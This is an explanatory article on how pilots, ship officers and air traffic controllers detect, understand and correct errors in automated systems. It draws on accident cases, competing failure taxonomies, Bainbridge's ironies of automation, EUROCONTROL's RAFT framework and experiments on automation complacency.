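# How operators detect, understand and correct automation errors

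## What automation errors are and why people must manage them

An automation error is an output, action or omission of an automated system that is wrong for the situation, whether or not any component has broken. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes one on a Malaysia Airlines flight from Australia, in which a Boeing 777 suddenly climbed 3,000 feet. The pilot immediately disconnected the autopilot and pointed the nose down. The aircraft jerked into a steep dive, then climbed rapidly again when the pilot throttled back to slow it, before the pilot regained control. The pilot had to act long before anyone knew the cause, which investigators traced to defective software that gave the flight computers incorrect speed and acceleration data.

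Automation here means a machine doing a job that a person could conceivably do. This is one of three definitions in use that Chiou (2024) lists in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*. The other two depend on how advanced the technology is, or on whether a device can run without continuous input. The operator is the person who works with or supervises the automation and can intervene, such as an airline pilot, a ship's watch officer, or a driver using cruise control.

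Error management means detecting, understanding and correcting errors after they occur, a definition that McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013) apply to automation in *Understanding human management of automation errors*. Error prevention aims to stop errors from occurring. In the Malaysia Airlines case, the pilot's recovery was error management, and the software fix that Boeing then ordered was prevention for later flights. According to *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management*, prevention relies on routines, standardisation and control, while management relies on flexibility and improvisation. Scholars disagree about how much error management covers, with some stressing the quick response that limits damage and others the learning that follows.

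### Kinds of automation error

Automation can be wrong in several ways, and each leaves the operator with a different problem.

- A miss is a real problem that the automation does not report. A smoke detector stays quiet while a pan smoulders on the stove.
- A false alarm is a report of a problem that does not exist. The same detector goes off because of steam from the shower.
- A wrong recommendation still leaves the decision to the person. A satnav proposes a route over a bridge that closed last month.
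- A wrong action does not wait for a decision. A car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there, which drivers call phantom braking.
- In a silent loss of function, the automation stops doing its job and no alarm or message announces it. A freezer's compressor dies, but the light still comes on when the door opens.
- Sometimes automation works as designed but not as the operator expects. A driver presses "resume" on the cruise control in a town, and the car accelerates to the speed stored on the motorway.

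The last two are harder to recognise than their descriptions suggest, and "silent" is a matter of degree, because crews can miss a signal that is present. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket after the cable from its GPS antenna frayed. The GPS and autopilot switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, and stopped correcting for wind and tide. Text on a display distinguished the two modes, but Sheridan and Nadler judge it too inconspicuous to draw the crew's attention. On an Airbus A300 off Florida, the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, disengaged without the pilots realising, although a green indicator had turned amber and a button light had gone out. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed they had last set, and it stalled.

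Another A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994 even though its autopilot was working as designed. The pilots had accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from a landing. They pushed the control column forward to continue the approach, which would usually have disconnected the autopilot but did not in this mode. The pilots kept pushing the nose down with the elevator while the autopilot raised it with the trim, until the aircraft became uncontrollable.

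### Where the operator's own errors come in

An operator error is something a person does or fails to do, such as misreading a display, skipping a check or typing the wrong code. In principle, it is easy to distinguish from an automation error, but the distinction is less clear when the operator enters a wrong input or selects the wrong mode, because the machine then carries out the mistake.

The loss of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 is the standard example. The pilot wanted the approach that begins at a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along its route. In that system "R" meant a different beacon, near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned towards mountains. The crew did not verify the entry, which can be called pilot error. But the approach chart labelled Rozo "R", while the computer required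 the full name and did not show that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest one. Sheridan and Nadler repeat seven possible explanations for how the keystroke led to the turn, ranging from crew procedure to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases.

Their review covers 37 accidents, and they conclude that almost all of them resulted from poor design of the human-machine system rather than random failure of the human or the machine. The two reviewers worked from summaries of longer reports and chose the cases themselves, so their judgement cannot be used to estimate what share of all accidents is due to poor design. It does show why the label "pilot error" explains so little. At Cali, the pilot made the wrong entry, but whatever had caused the turn, it was wrong for the situation and someone on board needed to notice it in time.

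### The dispute over "automation failure"

Researchers have argued over which of these events count as "automation failure". This matters especially to experimenters because a theory of how people respond to failure can look right or wrong depending on which failures they test. A narrow definition includes only faults in the automated system itself, while a broad one includes any automation behaviour that the operator did not expect. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) takes a position between the two. Skraaning and Jamieson, who study operators in nuclear control rooms, began from aviation events that the narrow definition did not cover.

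One classification sorts failures by mechanism, a characteristic pattern of behaviour that can be recognised as an event unfolds. It separates the mechanism from its root cause and from the operator's response. Elementary automation failures are isolated losses of equipment or function, such as the iced instruments that deprived Midwest Express Flight 490 of reliable airspeed readings. Systemic automation failures arise from the interaction of equipment, logic and functions, as on Air Transat Flight 236, where a working automatic system hid the failure of a component. Human-automation interaction breakdowns include hidden modes and a poor division of authority between person and machine. The fourth group, human and organisational slips and misconceptions, is not induced by the automation. It includes inadequate training and accidental disconnection, as on Eastern Air Lines Flight 401.

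Skraaning and Jamieson want experiments to use failures that resemble those in the field. They support their case with a review by Kanaan and Donmez, who could place 93 driving studies in the taxonomy. Of these, 82 tested unexpected or hidden modes of operation and only two tested systemic failures. Much of what researchers know about drivers and failing automation therefore comes from studies of a narrow range of failures.

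Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher best known for her work on situation awareness, objected on several counts, which Skraaning and Jamieson answer in a rejoinder. She complained that the taxonomy does not separate causes from effects, and she offered her own scheme, which lists triggering events, features of the automation, barriers and outcomes for human performance. They reply that a taxonomy classifies and was never meant as a causal model. She also charged that the fourth group blames operators; they point out that most of its entries already name causes such as poor usability, inadequate training or excessive workload. Her best objection is that no evidence shows people responding differently to the different categories. This they largely concede, and they say that simulator experiments on systemic failures are under way. Until results arrive, the categories are a good way to make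 sure a test programme has not left something out, and a poor basis for predicting what a crew will do. (Endsley and the pair also dispute whether more automation makes recovery worse, but definitions alone cannot settle that.)

A third scheme starts from how automation works inside. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, borrow a division of human behaviour from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, continuous control. Rule-based behaviour matches a familiar sign to a stored action. Knowledge-based behaviour reasons from an understanding of how the world works. An autopilot holding a heading resembles the first and a program that fires when certain conditions hold resembles the second. For the systems they discuss, they leave the third to people. From this they derive four classes:

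- basic failures, in sensors, actuators, power supplies and other hardware;
- design failures, where the automation does what its designers specified but they had another goal in mind or did not foresee the situation;
- coordination failures, where the operator cannot see, understand or control what the automation is doing, as when a driver has no quick way to override phantom braking;
- systemic failures, where several automated functions, the environment and the operators interact badly.

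Their main example is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that trimmed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. It originally acted when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It then trimmed for 8.5 seconds and repeated this for as long as the conditions lasted. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights that crashed, the angle-of-attack signal was false. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person watching that signal would have seen it indicate a stall from the start of the flight, while the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally, and would have concluded that the sensor had failed. MCAS had no means of detecting the failure. The pilots' instruments did not show the signal, but the pilots faced many other symptoms, because the same sensor also fed the stall warning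 and the corrections to airspeed and altitude.

Skraaning and Jamieson find the four classes intuitive but doubt that the last two follow from Rasmussen's levels. The objection is fair, but it makes the scheme only slightly less useful in practice. A more practical problem is that "systemic" means different things in the two taxonomies. Van Paassen's systemic class overlaps both the systemic failures and the interaction breakdowns of the other taxonomy.

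The 2009 Turkish Airlines crash near Amsterdam shows what an investigator gains from each approach. The autothrottle wrongly entered the mode meant for the last moments before touchdown and cut power, while the autopilot held the aircraft on its descent path until it stalled. Skraaning and Jamieson classify the event both as automation working outside its design conditions and as a hidden mode, which together come close to specifying a simulator scenario. Van Paassen's approach focuses on the interference between two functions, which is a matter for the designer. An investigator using Endsley's list would ask which barriers, such as a clearer display or better training, might have stopped the sequence. Mumaw's commentary, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), would narrow the inquiry to what the displays showed the crew about the automation's state, because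 an accident can happen even when automation performs as designed.

The label given to an event also affects who is blamed for it. Chiou warns that adjudicators will look to the technology's developers if the event is called an "automation failure", and to the operator and the training department if it is put down to "human performance challenges", while organisations and regulators that knew of a problem may escape blame in both cases. She would let one event carry several labels, so that everyone responsible for some part of it has to join the same discussion. This seems the better practice for investigators, but the distinctions matter much less to an operator in the middle of an event. As van Paassen and colleagues put it, operators care about function, and they see any loss of support or erroneous behaviour as a failure of the automation.

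### Bainbridge's ironies

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing operators in order to remove human error, according to Strauch's *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a tribute to Bainbridge's 1983 paper of the same title. Bainbridge argued that removing operators would expand the problem. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe an irony in her sense as a solution that increases the problem it was supposed to reduce.

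Bainbridge argues that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. But designers make errors too, and these stay in the system. Designers also leave the operator whatever nobody could work out how to automate, which she calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In practice, the operator has to monitor the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from automation requires skill, which decays when it isn't practiced. An operator who once moved a process smoothly to a new level may now set it oscillating, and then cannot tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of a clumsy correction. Knowledge of the plant fades too if it isn't used. The operator must also know what the process is doing at the moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a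 feel for this, but someone who must take over in a hurry has had no such preparation. Takeover comes when the process is already behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

Bainbridge thought monitoring automation was close to impossible for people. She cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

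Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost an engine near California and began to roll, which the autopilot countered. According to Sheridan and Nadler, the pilot was busy diagnosing the engine and did not notice the turned control wheel, one of the few signs of how much the autopilot was compensating. The wing finally dropped, and the pilot regained control at 9,500 feet. Bainbridge had argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The last irony she describes is that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

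Bainbridge reported no experiment, and a brief paper on process plants cannot show how often these difficulties cause harm elsewhere. She wrote that when a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic rather than left to people, and that if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Van Paassen and colleagues add the example of digital aircraft engine controls, which are so reliable that giving pilots direct manual control could not make flying safer. The case for having people manage automation errors is strongest where the surroundings are too varied for designers to foresee, the stakes are high, and there is time to act.

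Researchers have since named several of the conditions that Bainbridge described. Complacency is checking automation less than one should, given how fallible it is. Automation bias is using the automation's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who is out of the loop has not been actively controlling the process, and so is slower to notice problems and take over.

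## The stages of error management and the frameworks that describe them

Detecting, understanding and correcting an automation error are separate tasks, and a person can do one well and still fail at the next.

Detection means realising or suspecting that something is wrong, prompted by a cue such as an alarm, a frozen picture or an aircraft that turns the wrong way. Shorrock and Straeter (2004), in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, a report on air traffic management, stress that the operator has not yet located the problem or found its cause. One of their examples is a Pan American Boeing 707 whose autopilot disconnected gently at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic. The aircraft went into a steep spiral and lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. The pilots were skilled enough to save it, but they noticed the disconnection very late.

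Understanding begins when an operator suspects an error. It can include interpretation, which is working out what the error means for the task, and diagnosis, which is working out what caused it. An operator can suspect an error without having done either. For example, if the height shown beside an aircraft on a radar display jitters up and down by 500 feet, the controller knows that the figure is wrong but not how high the aircraft is. The pilot can report the height by radio, and the controller can then carry on working without learning whether the fault is in the aircraft or on the ground.

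Correction means using some idea of what is wrong to fix the error or its cause. People often need to mitigate the error first, which limits the harm but may leave the cause in place. Either step can fail even when everyone knows what has happened. At one European control centre, many controllers had no training in working with primary radar alone, which shows where aircraft are but not their callsigns or heights. If the secondary radar that supplies those details failed, they would recognise the loss but not know how to work without it.

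A single measure of how quickly people respond can hide which task slowed them down. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), participants controlled simulated air traffic with automation that did either more or less of the work. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, participants had to resolve it themselves, and those with the lower degree of automation did so faster. But resolving a missed conflict involves both noticing it and acting on it, so a designer cannot tell from this result alone whether the slower group needed a better display or more practice.

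### From human error to automation error

The stages come from research on how people recover from errors, including their own. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, examined reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System to find out who had caught each error and how. She divided the errors into slips, in which a pilot carries out the right intention wrongly; lapses, in which the pilot skips a required action; and mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. Most of the reported errors were lapses and mistakes, and in most of those cases air traffic control had to intervene. Pilots usually discovered lapses by chance, during routine checks of the aircraft's settings and performance.

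Few of the reports described slips. Alexander suggests that pilots catch slips before they become worth reporting, which is plausible but hard to confirm without reports of those slips. Her general argument is stronger. Pilots can compare the outcome of an action with what they intended, but a missing action gives them nothing to compare. Detection therefore depends on the kind of error, and it needs its own support, separate from efforts to prevent errors.

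Shorrock and Straeter's framework begins with detection, a stage they take from Kontogiannis (1999), on how users recover from errors in man-machine systems, and Kanse and van der Schaaf (2000), on the positive role of operators during incidents. They based the framework loosely on Kanse and van der Schaaf's, which covered technical failures as well as human ones. In the same period, Bove (2002) was developing a taxonomy of error management for a dissertation, which credits discussions with an error-recovery researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology.

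Operators who make a slip know what they meant to do, but to detect an automation error they must know what the machine should be doing, which they may understand poorly. They may also be unable to fix the cause of an automation error. A pilot who has set the wrong altitude can correct it, but a controller cannot rewrite the software that processes flight plans.

### RAFT, step by step

Shorrock and Straeter wrote their report for EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, as background to the Recovery from Automation Failure Tool (RAFT). Groups use it to predict how people would respond if a new system went wrong. The tool's framework has six parts: context, cause, problem, effects and exposure, recovery process, and outcome.

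Context covers all the surrounding conditions that can help or hinder recovery, including workload, communication with pilots, procedures, training, displays, the state of the individual, the team and practical matters such as staffing. One centre lost sixty communication lines after a fire, among them its landlines to airports. Controllers did not have the airports' full telephone numbers to hand because they had always used quick-dial buttons, so supervisors had to give them the numbers. Fortunately, traffic was light, and the centre had its lines back within six to eight hours.

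The cause of a technical failure may be another technical failure, an external event, or a human error or violation. In June 2000, for example, the UK's flight data system failed for several hours because new settings had triggered a latent software error. Engineers had installed the settings two days earlier to improve the printing of flight strips, which carry the details of each flight. Shorrock and Straeter trace all such causes to an "organisational loss of control", because they think an organisation should protect itself even against the weather as far as it reasonably can. This category is too broad to help an investigator much.

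Shorrock and Straeter distinguish two kinds of problem that other accounts treat as one. A technical failure happens in the equipment, while a functional disturbance reaches the controller when an automated function does not work or works incorrectly. Centres duplicate much of their equipment, so a standby often takes over after a technical failure and prevents a disturbance. In a disturbance, the function may be missing, late, wrong, out of sequence or directed at the wrong object, as when a reminder goes to the wrong controller. An electronic strip with believable but false data may be more serious than a dead strip printer, which is obvious. Shorrock and Straeter expect such errors to make up a growing share of problems as hardware becomes more reliable and software does more.

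Effects and exposure describe how much damage the disturbance can do before anyone recovers from it. The effects include the loss of safe service and extra work for controllers and pilots. Exposure is how long the hazard lasts and how many aircraft it affects. One centre lost all radar for a hundred seconds in the early morning, with no effect on the service. The loss of flight data matters little if the system restores itself within about three minutes, but one centre switches to manual operation if the data are not back after six minutes.

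During recovery, the controller and the engineer work in parallel. Both may detect the problem. The controller then interprets the disturbance, judging what is happening, how great the risk is, whether the function is still dependable and what else may be affected. The controller also mitigates, keeping aircraft apart by whatever means remain. The engineer diagnoses the technical failure and corrects it. This division reflects the time each has, since traffic may need attention at once and a repair can take hours. It also matches the views of the controllers Shorrock and Straeter interviewed, who did not regard diagnosing or correcting faults as part of their job.

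The division works only if controllers and engineers talk to each other. Engineers receive alarms for most failures, but they may depend on a controller to tell them about a duplicate aircraft symbol or a broken mouse. The message often passes through a supervisor, and one controller called the official route at his centre inefficient. The two professions also describe equipment differently, so a controller's account may lead an engineer to the wrong diagnosis.

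The outcome stage begins with another period of watching. People now look for something more definite than they did at detection, because they know what failed and may expect it to fail again. If recovery has not worked, they return to diagnosis or try another remedy, unless no time remains and the event becomes an incident with further consequences. A remedy that works can still have harmful side effects. Those caused by the controller's actions lead back to mitigation, while those caused by a repair count as a new cause and restart the whole process. Recovery can also succeed for one party and not the other, for example when engineers have restored a link but traffic is too heavy for controllers to start using it again.

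Shorrock and Straeter built the framework from published research and thirty interviews. They had spoken to 31 people, 17 in control and 14 in engineering, but left out a military controller to keep the accounts comparable. The number of centres is given as four in some places and three in others, and almost half of the interviewees came from one centre. Controllers seldom met functional disturbances, and some of the problems they discussed came from risk assessments and had never happened. The framework therefore organizes what practitioners and researchers believed about recovery, and nobody had yet checked its predictions against people recovering from failures. Shorrock and Straeter proposed doing so in simulators or live operations, and recommended further work to apply, test and refine the method.

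### Swapped labels on a radar display

Controllers at several of the centres reported that two aircraft sometimes exchange callsign labels on the radar display, an error that is a good test of the framework. An aircraft's transponder replies to the secondary radar with a code, and a computer on the ground looks up the code and displays the matching callsign beside the aircraft's symbol. At one centre the labels could swap when two aircraft passed close to each other, and at another the cause was an error in the database that links codes to callsigns.

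Suppose the labels of Flight 12 and Flight 34 are swapped. In RAFT's terms, the technical failure is in the code processing, and the disturbance is that the labelling function runs on time but produces the wrong content. Exposure starts with these two aircraft and extends to any other traffic the controller steers around them. No alarm sounds, and both labels look normal.

If a display mislabels Flight 12 as Flight 34, a controller who tells Flight 12 to turn left will see the symbol marked Flight 34 turn, even though the right pilot heard the call and obeyed. According to Shorrock and Straeter, seeing the wrong symbol turn may be the only way to detect such an error. Even then, the controller can only suspect it, because the pilot of Flight 34 might have obeyed a call meant for Flight 12.

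To find out which aircraft is which, the controller asks Flight 12 to "squawk ident". The pilot presses a button that makes the aircraft's symbol stand out on the radar display, and the symbol marked Flight 34 lights up. The controller now knows that the two labels have changed places, and can no longer be sure of the other labels on the screen. This is the interpretation stage, and the controller still doesn't know why the labels changed places.

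The controller can mitigate the error before the pilot replies by assigning the two aircraft different altitudes and having both pilots confirm them by radio. This is safe whichever label belongs to which aircraft. Meanwhile, the supervisor passes the problem to the engineers. They can correct a wrong database entry, but if the codes switched because the aircraft were close together, they may have to change the software, which takes longer.

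The division of labour is slightly less clear here, because controllers at two centres could take control of a track and correct the wrong data themselves. This corrects the display within moments and could make the matter seem closed, but if the database is at fault, the error will return with the next flight that uses the code. An engineer at one centre similarly warned that technical fixes can make a fault seem to disappear while hiding the underlying problem.

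Afterwards the controller watches whether the labels stay where they belong, and the engineers check that their repair has not disrupted other codes. If the labels swap again, the engineers have probably found the wrong cause, or only one of several.

### Whether the stages come in order

According to Shorrock and Straeter, Kanse and van der Schaaf found that the order of the phases varies in accident and near-miss data. People may begin to deal with a problem before they interpret and diagnose it, as the Malaysia Airlines pilot did, or do both at once. RAFT allows mitigation and correction to come before, after or alongside interpretation and diagnosis.

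Under time pressure, a controller or an engineer may try a quick remedy without a full diagnosis. Waiting to understand the problem first can be dangerous, for example in an alarm flood, when a single failure sets off hundreds of poorly prioritised alarms. Shorrock and Straeter warn that people then tend to hold back until they understand the situation better, by which time it may be too late. However, engineers often consider doing nothing, because some disturbances pass without help.

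Sometimes the stages cannot be pulled apart. Frank Lees, in his 1980 handbook on loss prevention in the process industries, described several ways in which people diagnose a disturbance:

- They respond to the first alarm with a rule of thumb that has worked for that fault before.
- They match the pattern on the control panel, at one moment or over time, to a pattern they remember.
- They work through a series of if-then rules.
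- They change something and watch what happens.

Operators who follow a rule of thumb hardly diagnose at all. Some operators act in order to understand, by changing something to see the effect. An engineer who reverts to an earlier software version to see whether a bug is still there may test an explanation and restore the service in one step.

The stages of error management depend on one another, but less strictly than a fixed sequence would imply. Operators cannot respond deliberately to a problem unless they at least suspect it, though a standby system may take over before anyone suspects anything. To mitigate the problem, they need to know which function has become unreliable, but not why. Correcting the cause usually requires some idea of what it is, although restarting a computer sometimes works without one.

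The full sequence of detection, diagnosis and correction therefore fairly describes the work of an engineer with one fault, enough time and a colleague keeping the traffic safe, but it is a poor description of what a pilot or controller does when harm is close. An assessor who marked that pilot or controller down for acting before diagnosing might be penalising the right decision. *Flight Deck Disturbance Management* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2007) reports a simulator study of the strategies pilots actually follow.

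A design team can use the model as a checklist, taking the stages in any order and asking whether someone would have the information, skill and time to carry out each one. In the case of the swapped labels, controllers lack the information to detect the error until an aircraft moves unexpectedly, because the display gives no sign that anything is wrong. Shorrock and Straeter recommend that systems show how far their data can be trusted, where possible, so that controllers do not have to infer it from subtle changes.

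### What influences each stage

A list of stages describes what people have to do to manage errors, but not why some people do it better than others. To address this, McBride and colleagues systematically reviewed research on human error and on how people work with automation. Their framework, which builds on earlier models, sorts the influences on error management into automation, person, task and emergent variables. Emergent variables, such as trust, arise from the combination of a particular person, automation and task.

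Experiments that Shorrock and Straeter had reviewed nine years earlier can illustrate each group:

- **Automation.** Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied.
- **Person.** Kessel and Wickens (1982) had people watch an automated tracking task for changes in how the system behaved. Those who had earlier controlled it by hand noticed the changes better than those who had only ever watched.
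- **Task.** In the work of Parasuraman and colleagues, participants monitored automation well when they had nothing else to do and worse when they also had other tasks to perform by hand.
- **Emergent.** Low and Donohoe (2001) simulated radar failures on two London control sectors and measured the controllers' situation awareness. It fell as the failure went on, mainly because the controllers became less sure where the aircraft were.

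Sorting the influences this way helps with choosing a remedy. A designer can change how the automation behaves, and a manager can change the training or the number of tasks a person has at once. Nobody can adjust trust or situation awareness directly, so improving them means changing something in the other three groups. RAFT lists workload, training and displays together under "context", without this distinction. McBride and colleagues use their grouping to identify the variables that design and training could change.

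The grouping does not show how strong each influence is, or whether it works the same way at every stage. Kessel and Wickens's results suggest it may not. Practice at controlling the system by hand helped people notice problems in the automated version, but what they learned from watching the automation did not carry over to controlling the system by hand. Training built around monitoring could therefore improve detection but do little to prepare operators for taking over manual control.

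Low and Donohoe's study also shows that laboratory tests that measure only detection miss much of how controllers respond to a failure. They tracked the controllers' eyes throughout each failure. When the secondary radar data disappeared, the controllers searched the display more slowly and concentrated on the areas around Heathrow and Gatwick, paying little or no attention to the rest. After a total radar failure, they kept scanning the blank screen for a while, much as they had before. When the secondary radar came back, they searched more and faster than before the failure.

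Shorrock and Straeter call this a rare study of its kind. They found many experiments on detection, but little research on how people check that a repair has worked, how air traffic teams cooperate during a disturbance, or how controllers return to automation once it is running again. In 2013, McBride and colleagues judged that researchers still did not understand well how people manage automation errors.

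## Detecting an error that no alarm announces

A silent failure triggers no alarm, so the operator has to look for it without knowing whether it is there. The operator has to choose what to check and how often, and needs something to compare it with. Checks have to be frequent enough to catch an error while there is still time to act before it does harm. A pilot on final approach may have only seconds to notice that the aircraft is losing speed, while a ship's officer far from land may have hours to notice that the ship has left its track.

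### What to compare with what

An operator can check which mode the automation is in, what target it is following and how it is moving the controls. The amber autothrottle indicator on the Airbus A300 that stalled off Florida was evidence of the automation's behaviour, whatever the aircraft's speed was at that moment. This kind of check can catch an error before it has any effect, but only if the operator knows what the automation should be doing.

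Checking the results takes less knowledge. The same pilots could have seen that they were flying slower than the speed they had set without knowing anything about autothrottle modes. But by then the error is already affecting the aircraft. Results can also look normal for a while when the automation compensates for a problem, as the China Airlines 747's autopilot did after an engine failed.

Neither check helps much when the automation acts on wrong data and shows the operator the same data. The autopilot of the Royal Majesty steered by a false GPS position, and the bridge displays used that position too, so the ship seemed to be on its track. Only an independent source could reveal the error. The ship carried one, a Loran-C receiver, which calculates a position from radio transmitters on land. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the grounding, the officers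 treated it as a backup for the GPS and did not compare the two positions.

A cross-check is of little use unless the second source is independent. Two instruments that share a sensor will agree when the sensor is wrong, and two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Shorrock and Straeter warn that common causes can affect duplicated systems.

Sometimes the operator is looking for a drop in the automation's accuracy rather than one particular error. Tan and colleagues call this silent reliability degradation, and point out that operators must infer it from sparse and partly random errors while they carry on with the task. This is hard because neither a single error nor ten correct outputs is strong evidence of whether accuracy has changed. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and the operator checks ten outputs. There is an 11% chance that all ten are correct. If accuracy had stayed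 at 95%, there would still be a 40% chance of finding at least one error.

### The chance of catching an error in time

Suppose an error is visible for 60 seconds. The operator checks the display that shows it every 90 seconds, and recognises the error in 80% of the checks made while it is visible. If the error is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, the chance that a check falls within its 60 seconds is 60/90, or 2/3. The chance of detection is then 2/3 × 0.8, or about 53%. The figures are invented, but changing them shows how much each factor affects the chance of detection.

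| Error visible for | Operator looks every | Chance of recognising it per look | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 90 seconds | 80% | 53% |
| 60 seconds | 90 seconds | 95% | 63% |
| 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 80% | 80% |
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 80% | 80% |
| 60 seconds | 45 seconds | 80% | 85% |
| 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 80% | 96% |

In this example, a much clearer display raises the detection rate by only ten percentage points, because a third of the errors appear and disappear before the operator looks. Keeping each error visible until the operator's next look raises the rate by 27 points, as does looking every minute.

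The figures in the last two rows, where the operator sometimes or always gets a second look, assume that this look is as likely to succeed as the first. That is reasonable if the operator missed the error because they were briefly distracted. But if they missed it because they do not know what a mode label means, the second look will fail for the same reason, and the chance of detection stays at 80% even if they look every 30 seconds.

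The calculation also assumes the looks are evenly spaced. If they come at random moments but still average one every 90 seconds, the chance in the first row falls from 53% to about 41%, because some looks bunch together and leave long gaps. A busy operator's looks are probably closer to random than to evenly spaced.

### The complacency experiments

How often people look depends partly on what they have come to expect. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on this, in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. The first appears to be the one described earlier in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), which had the same design and involved 24 adults.

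Those 24 people did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to hold the fuel in two main tanks at a set level. The automation did most of the third task, which was to watch four meters showing temperature and pressure. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a malfunction shifted a pointer away from the centre of its scale. When the automation caught the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the malfunction cleared itself.

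For some participants, the automation caught malfunctions at a constant rate, either 14 of every 16 (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56.25%). For the others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and in the last 20 minutes the automation stopped working altogether. The experimenters had told participants that the automation was not completely reliable, that they had to catch whatever it missed, and that they should concentrate on the tracking and the fuel.

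The constant and variable groups differed significantly in every ten-minute block except the first, though the 1993 paper puts the divergence at about 20 minutes. After the fourth block, the variable group detected more than 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the automation stopped, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

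The researchers could rule out several explanations. Both groups had detected malfunctions equally well when they did the task by hand, and they responded equally fast. The variable group had not neglected its other work either, since the two groups did not differ significantly in tracking or fuel management. The researchers explained the result with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, that people who always encounter a device in the same routine way form a view of it early and stop examining it.

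With the ten-second limit, by the arithmetic above, a participant who recognised every shifted pointer would still have had to look at the meters about every 12 seconds to catch 80% of the faults. Looking every 30 seconds would have caught only a third. A low detection rate in this experiment could therefore mean that participants looked at the meters only fairly modestly less often.

Within the constant group, people whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block did not do significantly better than people whose automation missed two. With so few participants, a real difference could easily have gone undetected, and a later experiment in the same kind of simulation did find one. *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation Induced Complacency* tested 120 non-pilots at three levels of reliability and found that high constant reliability increased complacency. Participants'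 workload ratings also fell over the sessions.

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes results that Parasuraman and others summarised in 1996. People who monitored the engine by hand while also doing the tracking and fuel tasks detected 70% of the malfunctions. When the monitoring was automated, they detected less than 40%, and pilots detected less than 60%.

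In early versions of the simulation, the meters were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the middle, which may be why people missed faults. Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the meters to the centre and tested 12 non-pilots, half with constant reliability of 87.5% and half with reliability that alternated as before. The constant group still monitored poorly, but the variable group did not. Putting a display in front of people is therefore not enough on its own to make them monitor it well, though the experiment cannot show whether the new position helped a little, because everyone had the central display.

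In these experiments the automation failed several times an hour, whereas an operator at work might meet one serious failure in years. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a session. Many participants who had other tasks to do missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it when it came late in the session. People therefore miss rare failures too, and if anything these should be harder to detect, since the operator has no earlier failure to learn from.

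Operators' other tasks strongly affect whether they detect failures. When participants in the 1993 study had only the meters to watch, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) found a similar result with simulated air traffic. Their participants only had to monitor the traffic for conflicts. Some had a computer aid that failed twice in a two-hour session, and they detected conflicts about as well as those without it. In these studies, competing work impaired detection more than the boredom of watching a quiet process, which had worried Bainbridge.

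### Whether sparse checking is a mistake

Neville Moray, who studied how people supervise industrial processes, objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and should look less often at a display that is seldom wrong. Even someone who does this perfectly will miss an error that appears and disappears between two looks. Moray defined complacency as looking less often than the best strategy requires, which nobody can establish by counting detections alone. Bagheri and Jamieson made a similar argument in 2004, after running the same kind of flight simulation with an eye tracker.

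In the earlier example, an operator who looks every 45 seconds instead of every 90 raises the chance of detection from 53% to 85%, but makes 40 extra looks an hour. If the error happens once in 100 hours, the operator makes 4,000 extra looks for each error that occurs, and 12,500 for each additional error caught. At two seconds a look, catching one more error takes about seven hours of attention. That is worthwhile if the error could bring down an aircraft, but not if it would only leave a reading slightly wrong.

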